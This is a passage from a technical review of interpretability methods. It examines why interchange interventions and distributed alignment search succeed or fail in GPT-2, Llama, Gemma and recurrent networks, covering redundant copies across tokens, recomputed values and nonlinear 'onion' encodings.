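Interchange interventions on the total are 100% accurate at every layer, including early ones where GPT-2 cannot have finished adding. A subspace that encodes all three numbers also determines their sum, so copying it produces the source's answer. For the same reason, a successful swap of X + Y in an early layer would not mean that the model had added X and Y. Stronger evidence of addition comes from a layer where swapping X + Y still works and swapping X alone does not.

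We should expect interchange intervention accuracy to be high for X + Y and Z together because, as with word entailment and negation in BERT, if a swap moves X + Y cleanly, the rest of the state must carry Z intact. Pîslar and colleagues attribute the preference for X + Y to the direction of attention. When GPT-2 processes Y, it can attend to X but not to Z, which comes later.

Because the site joins all the tokens, the sweep can show at which layer X + Y replaces X and Y, but not which token holds the sum. It could be Y's token, the second plus sign, Z or the equals sign. Movement between tokens cannot affect the scores, because a variable that moves stays within the joined site. So when X becomes harder to swap in GPT-2, either the model has merged it with other numbers or encoded it nonlinearly, or the search failed. On Alpaca's map, by contrast, accuracy in a cell can drop because the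 information has moved elsewhere.

### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

In the middle layers of GPT-2, most hypotheses have intermediate scores. Pîslar and colleagues infer that the model represents different quantities for different inputs. At layer 7, for instance, it might already have added X and Y in some sums but not in others. But a swap that transfers X + Y imprecisely on all inputs could produce the same average score.

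The two explanations predict different patterns of failure. Suppose IIA is 70%. If a swap works exactly when the base and the source both belong to a group of well-described inputs, that group must contain about 84% of all inputs, because $0.84^2 \approx 0.70$. If instead a random 30% of pairs fail, the largest set in which every swap works would have only a few dozen members among 1,000 inputs.

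Pîslar and colleagues looked for such groups by running swaps in both directions between all pairs of the 1,000 possible sums. For each hypothesis, a greedy search collects as many inputs as it can while keeping IIA within the group above a threshold. The method assigns the largest of these groups to its hypothesis, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs with the other hypotheses. Inputs that fit none of them go to the trivial hypothesis, whose only variable is the total. At layer 7, combinations such as Z with Y + Z covered more inputs than either hypothesis alone at thresholds of 0.9 and above, but not at 0.8.

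A combination can hardly do worse than its best member under this procedure, because the search starts with the largest single group, so the important result is how much the combination adds. Pîslar and colleagues report results for a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". At layer 10, with a threshold of 100%, single hypotheses covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

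The baseline for these figures is a swap that does nothing. Every variable in the logic task has two values. If all inputs in a group share the same value, no swap within the group should change the answer, so a swap that does nothing passes every test. One hypothesis could cover 32 inputs this way, and a second could cover half of the remaining 32, for a total of 48, or 75%. The combination that covers 88% beats this baseline, but the one that covers 75% only matches it. The addition task has much less of this problem, since at most 10% of its inputs share a value of X or of X + Y.

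Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) extended the sorting method in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They connect two inputs if swaps succeed in both directions, look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Their first example is GPT-2 small fine-tuned to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ compares two tokens and is true half the time. They searched for the final answer and found a rank-1 subspace at layer 7, position 77, with an IIA of about 78%.

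Sorting the inputs explained this score. In one group $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was always false, so the answer was simply $o_3$, and in the other it was always true. This suggests that the subspace holds only $o_3$, and we can check what score that would give. When the source's $o_3$ is true, the label and the output are both "true". When it is false, they agree only if $o_1 \wedge o_2$ has the same value in both inputs:

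$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.75^2 + 0.25^2\right) \approx 0.81$$

This is close to the measured 78%. A separate search also found $o_3$ at that site. The intermediate score came from a variable that matches the answer on some inputs, and sorting helped identify it. But in the group where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is true, the answer is always "true", so successful swaps within that group provide no evidence about what the site encodes.

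This problem is more serious in Li and colleagues' test on the RAVEL benchmark. They trained a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B to carry the language of a city, but its IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%. Sorting produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. They describe the subspace as faithful within these languages. But a swap that did nothing would also score perfectly within a single language, so a group has to contain different values of the variable to be informative.

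The method works better on a retrieval task with this kind of variety. Gemma-2-2B read ten statements about who filled which container with which liquid, then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the last token holds the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable in both directions. Li and colleagues found that the inputs the hypothesis described well mostly asked about the first three statements or the last one. A classifier that used only the relevant statement's position selected a group of inputs with an IIA of 90%. Another classifier, which used features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses a state as a small number of active features), reached 98%. If the four positions are equally common, making no intervention would succeed on only about a quarter of the pairs in such a group.

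Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already studied why the middle positions fail. They designed pairs of inputs for which three hypotheses predict different outputs. In one example, the base input says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. After a swap at the last token, a model that uses the position should answer "jam", the second item in the base list. A model that looks up the name should answer "ale", and one with a direct pointer to the item should answer "pie". Since "pie" is also the source's answer, they needed a further experiment to distinguish a pointer from a copied output.

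With 20 statements, position alone determined Gemma-2-2B's output near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of outputs in the middle. Many of the remaining outputs were items close to the predicted position, and others matched the name or the pointer. The failures in the middle therefore came partly from an imprecise position and partly from other mechanisms. Sorting inputs into groups cannot separate these causes because it assigns each input to a single hypothesis, even when several mechanisms affect it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead combined all three mechanisms in one causal model, which predicted next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

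## A variable spread over many token positions

Swaps can also fail because they change too few tokens. If several positions carry the same variable, the network can still get the base's value from the positions the swap leaves unchanged.

### Five copies and a majority vote

Suppose a network stores a yes/no variable $V$ at five token positions. In each position's state, the component along a unit vector $u$ is +1 for yes and −1 for no. A later layer outputs the majority sign of the five components. We score swaps only on pairs where $V$ differs between base and source, so a swap that never changes the output gets 0%.

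Swapping $m$ copies gives the source $m$ votes and leaves the base with $5-m$. The output changes when $m > 5-m$, which means at three copies or more:

| Copies swapped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A swap at a single position can change at most one vote, whatever its rank. Accuracy is therefore 0% at every rank from 0 to $d$, even though a probe would read $V$ perfectly from any of the five positions. Swapping two positions also gives 0% at every rank.

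The joined site has $5d$ dimensions. The difference between source and base that relates to $V$ is $\pm 2(u,u,u,u,u)$, which lies along the single direction $(u,u,u,u,u)/\sqrt{5}$. Swapping that direction changes all five votes, so the best achievable accuracy is 100% at every rank from 1 to full rank. Swapping $(u,u,u,0,0)/\sqrt{3}$ also works because it changes three votes, but swapping $(u,u,0,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$ fails because it changes only two. If each position instead gets a separate rank-1 swap, accuracy jumps when the total rank reaches 3.

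In practice the jump would be less sharp. If each swapped copy changes its vote with probability 0.8, independently of the others, swapping three copies succeeds 51% of the time, four 82% and five 94%.

The flat curve also depends on each position having only one vote. If the later layer instead summed the components, a whole-state swap at one position would move the total from −5 to −3 and leave the answer unchanged. But a learned direction that pushed this component above +4 could flip the answer by itself. DAS trained with cross-entropy often overshoots, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found, so it may succeed at a single position where whole-state patching fails.

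A variable can also consist of separate parts rather than copies. In the film review that Tanyel and Ayvaz gave to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the base and source differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word at layer 2 moves the log odds about half as far as patching the whole layer. The effects of patching separate parts add up, whereas patching copies has a large effect only when they are patched together.

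*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a model combines a word's tokens into one representation at the last token. Corrupting all the intermediate tokens together does 1.4 to 1.6 times as much damage as the total from corrupting them one at a time, which suggests that the tokens are partly redundant.

### Tasks that a model infers from examples

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, looked for where a model represents the task it is performing. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a task, such as "cat" with the output "CAT", followed by a new input. The model had to infer the task from these examples, which is called in-context learning. It did so with 96–100% accuracy on all eight tasks.

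In a typical test, the base prompt demonstrates repeating a word and the source prompts demonstrate capitalising one. If the swap succeeds, the model capitalises the final input in the base prompt. Cheng and Zhang replaced whole states with the average over ten source prompts at each position.

From layer 4 onwards, a simple classifier identified the task with 100% accuracy using the state at the last token of the demonstrations. Replacing that state did not transfer the task at any of the 28 layers, and neither did replacing the state at the first token of the new input. Setting the last demonstration token's state to zero at layer 14 did not lower the model's accuracy.

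Replacing all the demonstrations' output tokens at layer 8 worked in 94% of 50 trials, and replacing every demonstration token worked in 96%. Replacing only the input tokens, or only the last demonstration, gave 0%. Cheng and Zhang also replaced random subsets of the output tokens, for three pairs of tasks:

| Output tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
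| Successful transfers | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

The model performs the original task perfectly well without the last output position, which conflicts with Cheng and Zhang's conclusion that each position contributes necessary information. A vote among the positions fits the evidence better, since losing one copy of the variable would not matter but changing the task would take many. Intervening on ten of the 19 tokens succeeded only 10% of the time, though ten would be a majority if the votes were equal. Perhaps some tokens count for more than others, or changing the task takes more than a bare majority. Cheng and Zhang tested no subsets between 10 and 19 tokens, so we don't know where accuracy rises.

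As controls, they inserted states from a random source and noise of matching size, and both gave 0%. Shuffling the correct source states among the positions gave 55% for the pair above, versus 95% in the right order. (The paper's text gives 0% for this control, but its table gives 55%.) Shuffling would make no difference if the positions held fully interchangeable copies, so the states are only partly interchangeable.

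The 96% comes from one of the best pairs. Only 7 of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks reached 50%, and most of the others scored 0%. All seven involve capitalising a word, repeating it, counting its letters or doubling a number. Cheng and Zhang argue that the demonstration tokens encode an output format, such as a single word, and that swaps work only between compatible formats.

Some of these results have simpler explanations. The final input still comes from the base prompt, and many tasks make no sense on another task's inputs. Doubling is undefined for words, so swapping the doubling task into a capitalising prompt was bound to fail. The reverse swap scored 100%, but capitalising a number leaves it unchanged, so the model only had to copy its input.

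In another test, the source task was repeating a word twice and the base task was repeating it $N$ times. The score was 100% for $N = 2$ and 0% for $N = 3$ or 4. Cheng and Zhang take this as strong evidence that the number of output tokens must match, but a swap with no effect would give the same scores.

### What whole-state swaps imply for subspaces

These experiments measure only the full-rank end of each curve. At a single position, failure at full rank makes success at lower ranks unlikely, because a subspace swap moves less of what the source's state contains, though it could still succeed by overshooting. At the joined site, the output tokens together clearly carry enough to change the task. But the swap also replaces everything else in those states, so we don't know how many dimensions the task needs.

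The single-position tests also left out the last token of the prompt, an obvious candidate because the model produces its answer there. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) copied that token's state from prompts with demonstrations into prompts without any. In Gemma 3 models this restored accuracy on most of the 14 simple tasks, although two counting tasks recovered less than half of their normal accuracy. States from other formatting tokens mostly failed, even though a probe could identify the task from nearly all of them.

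The prompts without demonstrations contain nothing that would counteract the inserted state. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that such a state works like a single representative demonstration. If so, five intact demonstrations might outweigh its effect.

The best positions to patch may also change with depth. In one task from *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), patching all the demonstrations' answers works best in earlier layers, and patching a single position works best in later ones. This suggests that the task representation is first spread across the answers and later concentrated at one position. A single-position sweep would find the concentrated representation only if it included that position and the later layers.

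### Recomputing the old value

Suppose the majority network writes the result of its vote to a sixth position at layer 10, and the output depends only on that position. Swapping the sixth position's state at layer 12 changes the answer, but swapping it at layer 8 has no effect, because layer 10 then writes the base input's value there from the five unaltered copies. Even a perfect swap at this position therefore fails if it is made before layer 10 writes the result.

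Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, found such an edge in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model. Each prompt has a table that assigns symbols to four languages, a short passage, and then a question asking for the symbol of the passage's language. If the base passage is Japanese and the source passage is Turkish, a swap that transfers only the language should produce the base table's symbol for Turkish. Mazaheri replaced the whole states of the last twelve tokens, which come after the passage.

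The table gives the share of answers with the predicted symbol, minus the average share for the two symbols that neither language predicts. The ranges cover three ways of pairing the prompts.

| Layer of the swap | Excess of the predicted symbol | Answers that still match the base |
|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | about 0 points | 91–93% |
| 36 | 7–11 points | 81% |
| 39 | 30–40 points | 55% |
| 42 | 32–38 points | 53% |
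| 45 | 23–34 points | 45% |
| 48–57 | 14–32 points | 17–21% |

In the last row, many answers match neither language, which suggests the swap copies the source's finished answer rather than its language. The results at layers 36 to 42 are easier to interpret. In gemma-4-31B-it, which has 62 layers, swaps likewise had no stable effect in the first 55% of the network and began to work at layer 37.

Mazaheri tested what happens to a value after an early swap by replacing one token's state and measuring how strongly the source's language was still present at layers 46 to 51. After a swap at layer 33, it had disappeared. After a swap at layer 36, about half as much remained as after swaps at layer 39 or later, where the amount levelled off.

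Mazaheri thinks that later layers most likely read the base's language from the passage again. The levelling off supports this, because if the value weakened gradually, it would survive better when fewer layers remained. Attention also brings most of the information about the language into the final tokens at layer 39. But Mazaheri notes that later layers may overwrite the value for other reasons, that normalisation may weaken it, or that it may be incompatible with the surrounding states.

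Also replacing the last twelve tokens of the passage made no difference, but this test is inconclusive because the rest of the passage still shows the language. A better test, which Mazaheri did not run, would stop later layers from attending to the passage after an early swap.

Here too, the effect grew with the number of tokens replaced. Replacing only the final token raised the predicted symbol's excess by 2.5 points, which is within noise, while replacing four tokens raised it by 12.5, six by 29 and twelve by 34. Replacing only the final token still significantly raised the predicted symbol's score relative to the other symbols, but usually not enough to change the answer.

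Cheng and Zhang's swaps of all demonstration tokens also mostly fail at early layers, with 5% success at layer 0, 15% at layer 4 and 96% at layer 8. The 5% and 15% figures are uncertain because they report ten trials at each of the earlier layers, which cannot produce either percentage. Recomputation is a poor explanation for the early failures because no intact demonstrations remain, and averaging is a more likely one. Early states mostly represent individual words, and an average over ten different words represents none of them well. Using the states of a single source prompt at layer 0 would be almost the same as showing the model that prompt's demonstrations, and should nearly always work.

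### Counting in recurrent networks and transformers

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) compares networks that can recompute a variable with networks that can't. The networks read 1 to 20 items and then a trigger token, after which they had to produce one response token per item. One hypothesised algorithm keeps a count that goes up with each item and down with each response. If the count is 2 in the base and 1 in the source, replacing the base's count with the source's should make the network produce one fewer response.

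Grant and colleagues used DAS to swap the count at a single time step, and counted a trial as correct only if the whole remaining sequence was right. IIA was 95% in GRUs and 99% in LSTMs, two kinds of recurrent network. In two-layer transformers it was 11% or 13%, depending on the position encoding. Each transformer figure is the better result from ranks 24 and 64 in a 128-dimensional state.

Whole-state swaps also failed in the transformers. Replacing a response token's entire state after the first layer left the rest of the output unchanged in 96% of trials. This result is also evidence against the explanation that the token encodes the variable nonlinearly, because swapping the whole state moves a variable however it is encoded.

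A recurrent network carries everything it remembers in one state, so it has no other source for a count installed there. In a transformer, each later token can attend to the original items and recompute the count. Grant and colleagues tested an algorithm that does this by adding 1 for every item and subtracting 1 for every response. Swapping a single token's contribution gave an IIA of 80%. The IIA was 93.5% in transformers trained with filler tokens, which prevent the model from inferring the count from position.

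They also proved that a transformer needs at least $t$ layers to keep a running state for $t$ steps if it builds each state from the previous one. Information can move to another token only once per layer, so two layers are too few to pass a count along 20 items.

### Testing several positions together

There is evidence that a variable is spread over many token positions if swaps fail at every rank at each single site but a linear swap works at a joined site. The single-site tests need to include the full rank and any token where the network might gather the variable. At the joined site, the experimenter has to leave some positions unchanged or swap only a proper subspace, because replacing every position at a layer always reproduces the source's answer. Cheng and Zhang tested single and joined sites but swapped only whole states. Grant and colleagues tested several ranks but did not try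 to swap the count across joined positions.

Testing positions two at a time may not be enough to reveal redundancy. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effect of patching a site alone with the effect it adds when they also patch one other region of the same layer. This comparison would reveal the redundancy if three copies decided the answer by majority vote, because the second swap would flip the answer, but with five copies two swaps would still do nothing. When patching a second region helped in their tasks, it added a median of only 0.002 of the total effect, so pairs of copies seem to have been rare.

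The order in which the experimenter adds positions also matters. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) considers models that must combine a long sequence of permutations, or reorderings. A model could combine neighbours first, then neighbouring pairs, and so on. With 16 steps, the last stage would read the first half's result at position 8, and the stage before it would read position 4.

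If an experimenter replaces positions from the left, the number needed to change the answer therefore doubles from one layer to the next. Swapping position 8 alone should work just as well, so the doubling doesn't show that the variable occupies all those positions. Replacing random subsets of positions, as Cheng and Zhang do, helps distinguish a variable spread over many positions from one held at a single position.

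A search for a subspace at a joined site can also overfit more easily, because it has more free parameters. A rank-$k$ subspace of $p$ joined positions has $k(pd-k)$ of them. For Llama-3.2-3B, with $d = 3072$, a rank-64 subspace has about 190,000 free parameters at one position and 3.7 million at 19 joined positions.

Even a single direction $v$ can fit many pairs by chance. The swap adds $(v^\top\Delta_i)\,v$ to the base state for pair $i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the source state minus the base state. If these differences are linearly independent, the search can choose any pattern of values for $v^\top\Delta_i$, up to an overall scale. It could then push each training pair towards its required answer without finding a variable. This is possible for at most 3,072 pairs with one position and 58,368 with 19. The pushes would be arbitrary on new pairs, so success on held-out pairs is especially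 important for joined sites.

Using the same $k$ directions at every position keeps the number of parameters at $k(d-k)$. This works for the majority network because all five copies lie along $u$, but it could miss copies that lie along different directions. It also does not prevent overshooting. Tigges and colleagues (2024) patched one sentiment direction at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4b and reported 109.8% of the full effect, although patching the whole layer gives exactly 100%. They had trained the direction only at the adjective. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, so the excess in this model may be due to chance.

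## A variable that no linear subspace isolates

A swap can also fail at a site that contains all the information later layers receive about a variable, because the network stores the variable in the same dimensions as another quantity it uses. Swapping a small subspace leaves too much of the old value in place, and swapping a larger one also overwrites the other quantity.

A site encodes a variable nonlinearly if later layers get the variable's value from the state at that site, but no subspace of any rank from 0 to $d$ can swap that value without changing the other variables in use. Without the condition on the other variables, whole-state patching would always count as a success.

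The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store features along linear directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. It lists token positions in a recurrent network and weekdays on a circle among the counterexamples to the strong version. Only the recurrent network example fits the definition above, because a two-dimensional subspace can contain the circle of weekdays.

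### Two digits in one number

Suppose a one-dimensional state holds two digits as $h = 10a + b$, and later layers output both digits. The base input has $a = 4$ and $b = 7$, so $h = 47$. The source input has $a = 8$ and $b = 2$, so $h = 82$. Swapping $a$ alone should give 87, but a one-dimensional space has only two subspaces. Rank 0 leaves 47 and rank 1 gives 82. If all digits are equally common, IIA is 10% at both ranks, because rank 0 succeeds only when the two inputs share $a$, and rank 1 only when they share $b$.

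The correct edit adds $10(a_s - a_b)$, which is 40 here. A linear swap can't produce this number because it uses only the difference between the states, which is 35. The states 41 and 76 also differ by 35, but the correct edit for them is 30. Computing the correct edit requires splitting each state into its digits, which is a nonlinear step.

Reading $a$ is much easier than swapping it. A linear regression on $h$ explains 99% of the variance in $a$, and a linear classifier with ten classes recovers it perfectly.

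### A weekday on a circle

A model could place the seven weekdays at equal steps around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), and its later layers could select the day closest in angle. If the plane holds nothing else, swapping both coordinates always gives the source's day.

A rank-1 subspace is not enough. With Monday in the base and Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97), in the source, swapping only the second coordinate gives (1, 0.97), which lies at 44 degrees, closest to Tuesday at 51 degrees. The same swap gives the right day on only 17 of the 49 pairs. Other single directions also fail, because a swap along a direction keeps the base's component perpendicular to it and therefore cannot move a day to the other side of the circle.

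*Arithmetic in the Wild* tested a real case by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is three days after Friday?" It ran DAS at ranks 1 to 8 for weekdays and months, and the largest rank usually worked best. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either the starting day or the number of days gave an IIA above 95%. A rank-8 subspace can contain seven average states regardless of the curve they lie on.

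The model seems to do this calculation by ordinary addition rather than by using the circle. Probes detected a circle at the token that names the starting day, but not at the last token in layer 18, where the model adds the day and the offset as ordinary numbers. It later converts the sum to a day or month. When the experimenters moved the result for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, which is 6 + 8. We therefore cannot infer from a circular arrangement at one site which variable to swap at another.

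### Two bits and their exclusive-or

Suppose a network stores two variables, $p$ and $q$, along perpendicular directions, and each is either −1 or +1. The variable $V$ is their exclusive-or, which is true when they differ. No linear classifier can get $V$ right for all four combinations of $p$ and $q$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes whether a network represents features linearly from whether a linear readout can recover them. In this example, the network represents $p$ and $q$ linearly and a linear readout can recover them, but neither is true of $V$.

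If later layers read only $V$ from the plane, swapping the whole plane works every time. The swap also replaces $p$ and $q$, but nothing else depends on them.

Suppose instead that later layers also use $p$. Take the base state (1, 1) and the source state (−1, 1). Moving $V$ while keeping $p$ requires the state (1, −1). Swapping nothing leaves (1, 1), and swapping the plane gives (−1, 1). Swapping along the unit vector $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ gives

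$$(-\cos 2\theta,\; 1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The second component is never negative, so no direction works for this pair. We can instead use nonlinear coordinates, describing the state by $p$ and the product $pq$, which is −1 exactly when $V$ is true. We then swap the product and recover $q$ from $p$ and the new product.

The examples cover all four combinations of what a linear classifier can read and what a linear swap can isolate:

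| State | Variable | Linear classifier reads it | Linear swap isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10a + b$ | $a$ | yes | no |
| Weekday on a circle | weekday | yes | yes, at rank 2 |
| $p$ and $q$, later layers use only $V$ | $V$ | no | yes, at rank 2 |
| $p$ and $q$, later layers use $V$ and $p$ | $V$ | no | no |

In both cases where linear swaps fail, the variable shares its dimensions with another quantity that the network uses. Curvature alone doesn't cause the failure. We should therefore expect nonlinear encoding mainly where a network has to store a lot in few dimensions.

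### Recurrent networks that repeat a sequence

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found such a variable in GRUs. Each network read one to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a start marker, and had to reproduce the sequence. As it did so, it received its own previous output as input. As in the recurrent networks that count, a single state vector is the network's only record of the input.

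The first experiment tested whether each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. Suppose the base sequence is M F Q H and the source is C B A K. Copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source into the base should make the network output C F A H. A trial counts as correct only if the whole output matches the target sequence.

Their version of DAS learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to one position or to none, so it learned the subspace sizes instead of testing a grid of ranks.

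The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that sees its own output, because it could look up the pair that starts with the token it has just produced. Under this hypothesis, changing one token requires swapping the two pairs that contain it, so the source must also match the base on the neighbouring tokens.

The table includes a third intervention, the "onion" edit.

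| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear swap, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear swap, pairs of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The largest networks store each token in its own subspace, and medium-sized networks store pairs of tokens this way. Both linear hypotheses fail almost completely in the two smallest networks, although those networks repeat the sequences well.

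The search might have failed on small states, so Csordás and colleagues trained control networks that did not receive their own output. With a state of size 64, swapping pairs worked 95% of the time in these networks, so DAS can find subspaces in a state this small. The control network also solved the task perfectly without a nonlinear code, so lack of space doesn't force a network of this size to use one.

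### Storing positions at different magnitudes

Csordás and colleagues found a clue in the GRU's update gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state. In the largest network, each coordinate's gate closes abruptly at a particular time, so different coordinates store different tokens. In the small network, all the gates close gradually together, so later tokens enter the same coordinates at smaller and smaller magnitudes.

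In a one-dimensional version, each token is +1 or −1, and the first three tokens enter the state at scales 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence +, −, + gives

$$h = 1 - 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76$$

The sign of $h$ is positive, so the first token is +. Subtracting its contribution leaves −0.24, so the second token is −. Adding back 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is +. This works for any sequence length if each scale is less than half the previous one, because each token then outweighs all later tokens combined. The code resembles $10a + b$, with token positions in place of the tens and units. Csordás and colleagues call it an onion representation because the network peels off one layer to reach the next. The network can do this because it receives each token it produces and can remove that token's contribution.

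To change the second token from − to +, we add 0.8. In the real network, the corresponding edit for position $j$ is

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training learns one vector $e$ for each of the 30 tokens, which serves at every position, and the vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$, which set the scale. This edit changed the token correctly in 87% of trials with a state of size 64. Fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the exponential decay, reduced that to 21%.

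Extra parameters alone don't explain the edit's success. For a state of size 64, the edit has 2,176 trained parameters. The linear search has 2,016 free parameters in its rotation alone, and it also learns the assignment of dimensions. Both were trained on a million sequences, too many for either to have memorised the answers.

The onion edit differs from a standard swap in that the experimenter supplies the old and new tokens, whereas in DAS the new value has to come from the source's state. Csordás and colleagues show that the two interventions are equivalent if a probe can first decode every token from the state. For size 64, their peeling probe decoded 97% of sequences correctly, compared with 1% for an ordinary linear probe and 4% for a small nonlinear network that predicted all positions at once. A researcher who used only standard probes would have concluded that the state hardly contained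 the sequence.

The onion edit also works in the largest networks, where each position has its own subspace. Its scale can decay at a different rate in each coordinate, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that this lets it imitate gates that shut one after another. The edit's success alone therefore does not show that a code is nonlinear. In the small networks, the evidence for a nonlinear code is that the onion edit succeeds and the linear swaps fail.

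### A code that also rotates

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, looked for the onion code in an LSTM that repeats English words sound by sound. They found that a sound changes the state less at later positions, as the onion account predicts. But the direction of the change for a given sound also rotates from one position to the next, and the directions for distant positions are nearly perpendicular.

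The extended edit, called a spiral, also rotates pairs of coordinates through an angle that grows steadily with position. The experiments replaced one sound in a word and counted only exact matches with the whole predicted word as correct.

| Edit | DAS, single sounds | DAS, pairs | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word to invented word | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Invented word to real word | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
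| Real word to real word | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The rotation raises accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72 when the scale only decays, but slightly lowers it with the original onion scale, which already lets the direction drift. Momeni and colleagues also fitted a separate edit for each position, without a formula connecting them. The best version reached 0.78 on the first type of edit, so the spiral formula achieves most of the accuracy an additive edit can reach.

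DAS scores for single sounds in the same network range from 0% to 57%, depending on which words the test uses. The decoder has learned which sound sequences occur in English, so it may correct an imprecise swap when the result is a real word. A low linear score on unnatural inputs is therefore weaker evidence of nonlinear encoding than it appears.

The rotation also makes the difference between the two kinds of code a matter of degree. If the directions for different positions were fully perpendicular, each position would have its own subspace and linear swaps would work. Networks may fall anywhere between a pure onion and separate subspaces. Momeni and colleagues studied only one trained network, so we don't know how a network's size affects where it falls.

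### Curved representations in language models

Several papers from 2026 study curved arrangements of states in transformers. Most change a state by a chosen amount to influence the output (steering) rather than swap states to test an intermediate variable.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. The model's states for different means lie along a curve, yet linear probes distinguish nine means with 87–99% accuracy, depending on the layer. To move the predicted mean from 300 to 500, they first added part of the average difference between the states for 300 and 700. This shifted the predictions but also made them much more spread out. Moving the state along the fitted curve kept the spread closer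 to its original value.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the layer-28 states for each answer, such as each weekday, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They moved the state from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it produces without intervention.

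| Task | Average distance, straight line | Average distance, along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On the straight path, probability often jumped between answers that are not neighbours. The reverse check was to search for states that would produce natural outputs at every step, without using the fitted curve. The resulting paths followed the curve better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

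These are good reasons not to stop halfway along a straight line. But the results do not show that linear swaps fail, because both paths start and end at the same states, and an interchange intervention goes directly to a value from a real input, skipping the points in between. Wurgaft and colleagues also note that all their experiments control the model's answer rather than an intermediate variable.

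Other evidence has similar limits. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that nonlinear steering changed three of four behaviours more than linear steering in two models, but a larger change doesn't show that the edit left everything else intact. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a language model's character count lies on a curve that many attention heads build together, so swapping the output of one head would move only part of the count. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) grouped the states of nine model checkpoints into curved clusters and compared them across layers, but did not intervene on them. *Context Is King* (2026) did patch states, but according to its limitations section, patching locates a computation without showing that the model uses the curve itself.

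### What identifies a nonlinear encoding

A low linear IIA has many possible causes, so a convincing case needs four results together:

- The network performs the task correctly, so its own errors do not explain the failed swaps.
- A probe can decode the variable at the site, and patching the whole state there changes the output.
- Linear IIA stays near its floor at every rank, both at the single site and at joined sites, which rules out a variable spread over many tokens, like the tasks that models infer from examples.
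- A simple map, whose form the researchers chose before training, gives a high IIA on held-out inputs.

None of the language-model experiments above provides all four results. The small GRUs come close, and they have only one state to swap, so joined sites are not an issue. The main gap is that DAS learned the subspace sizes, so we have no separate score for each rank. A sweep at fixed ranks would make the linear failure more certain.

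### Why a freely learned map proves less

An experimenter who doesn't know the right formula can train a general invertible network as the alignment map. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) includes learned nonlinear maps of this kind among methods that extend DAS. Kim (2026) found in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* that such a map changed the behaviour of two models far more than a linear one trained the same way, mostly in the middle layers.

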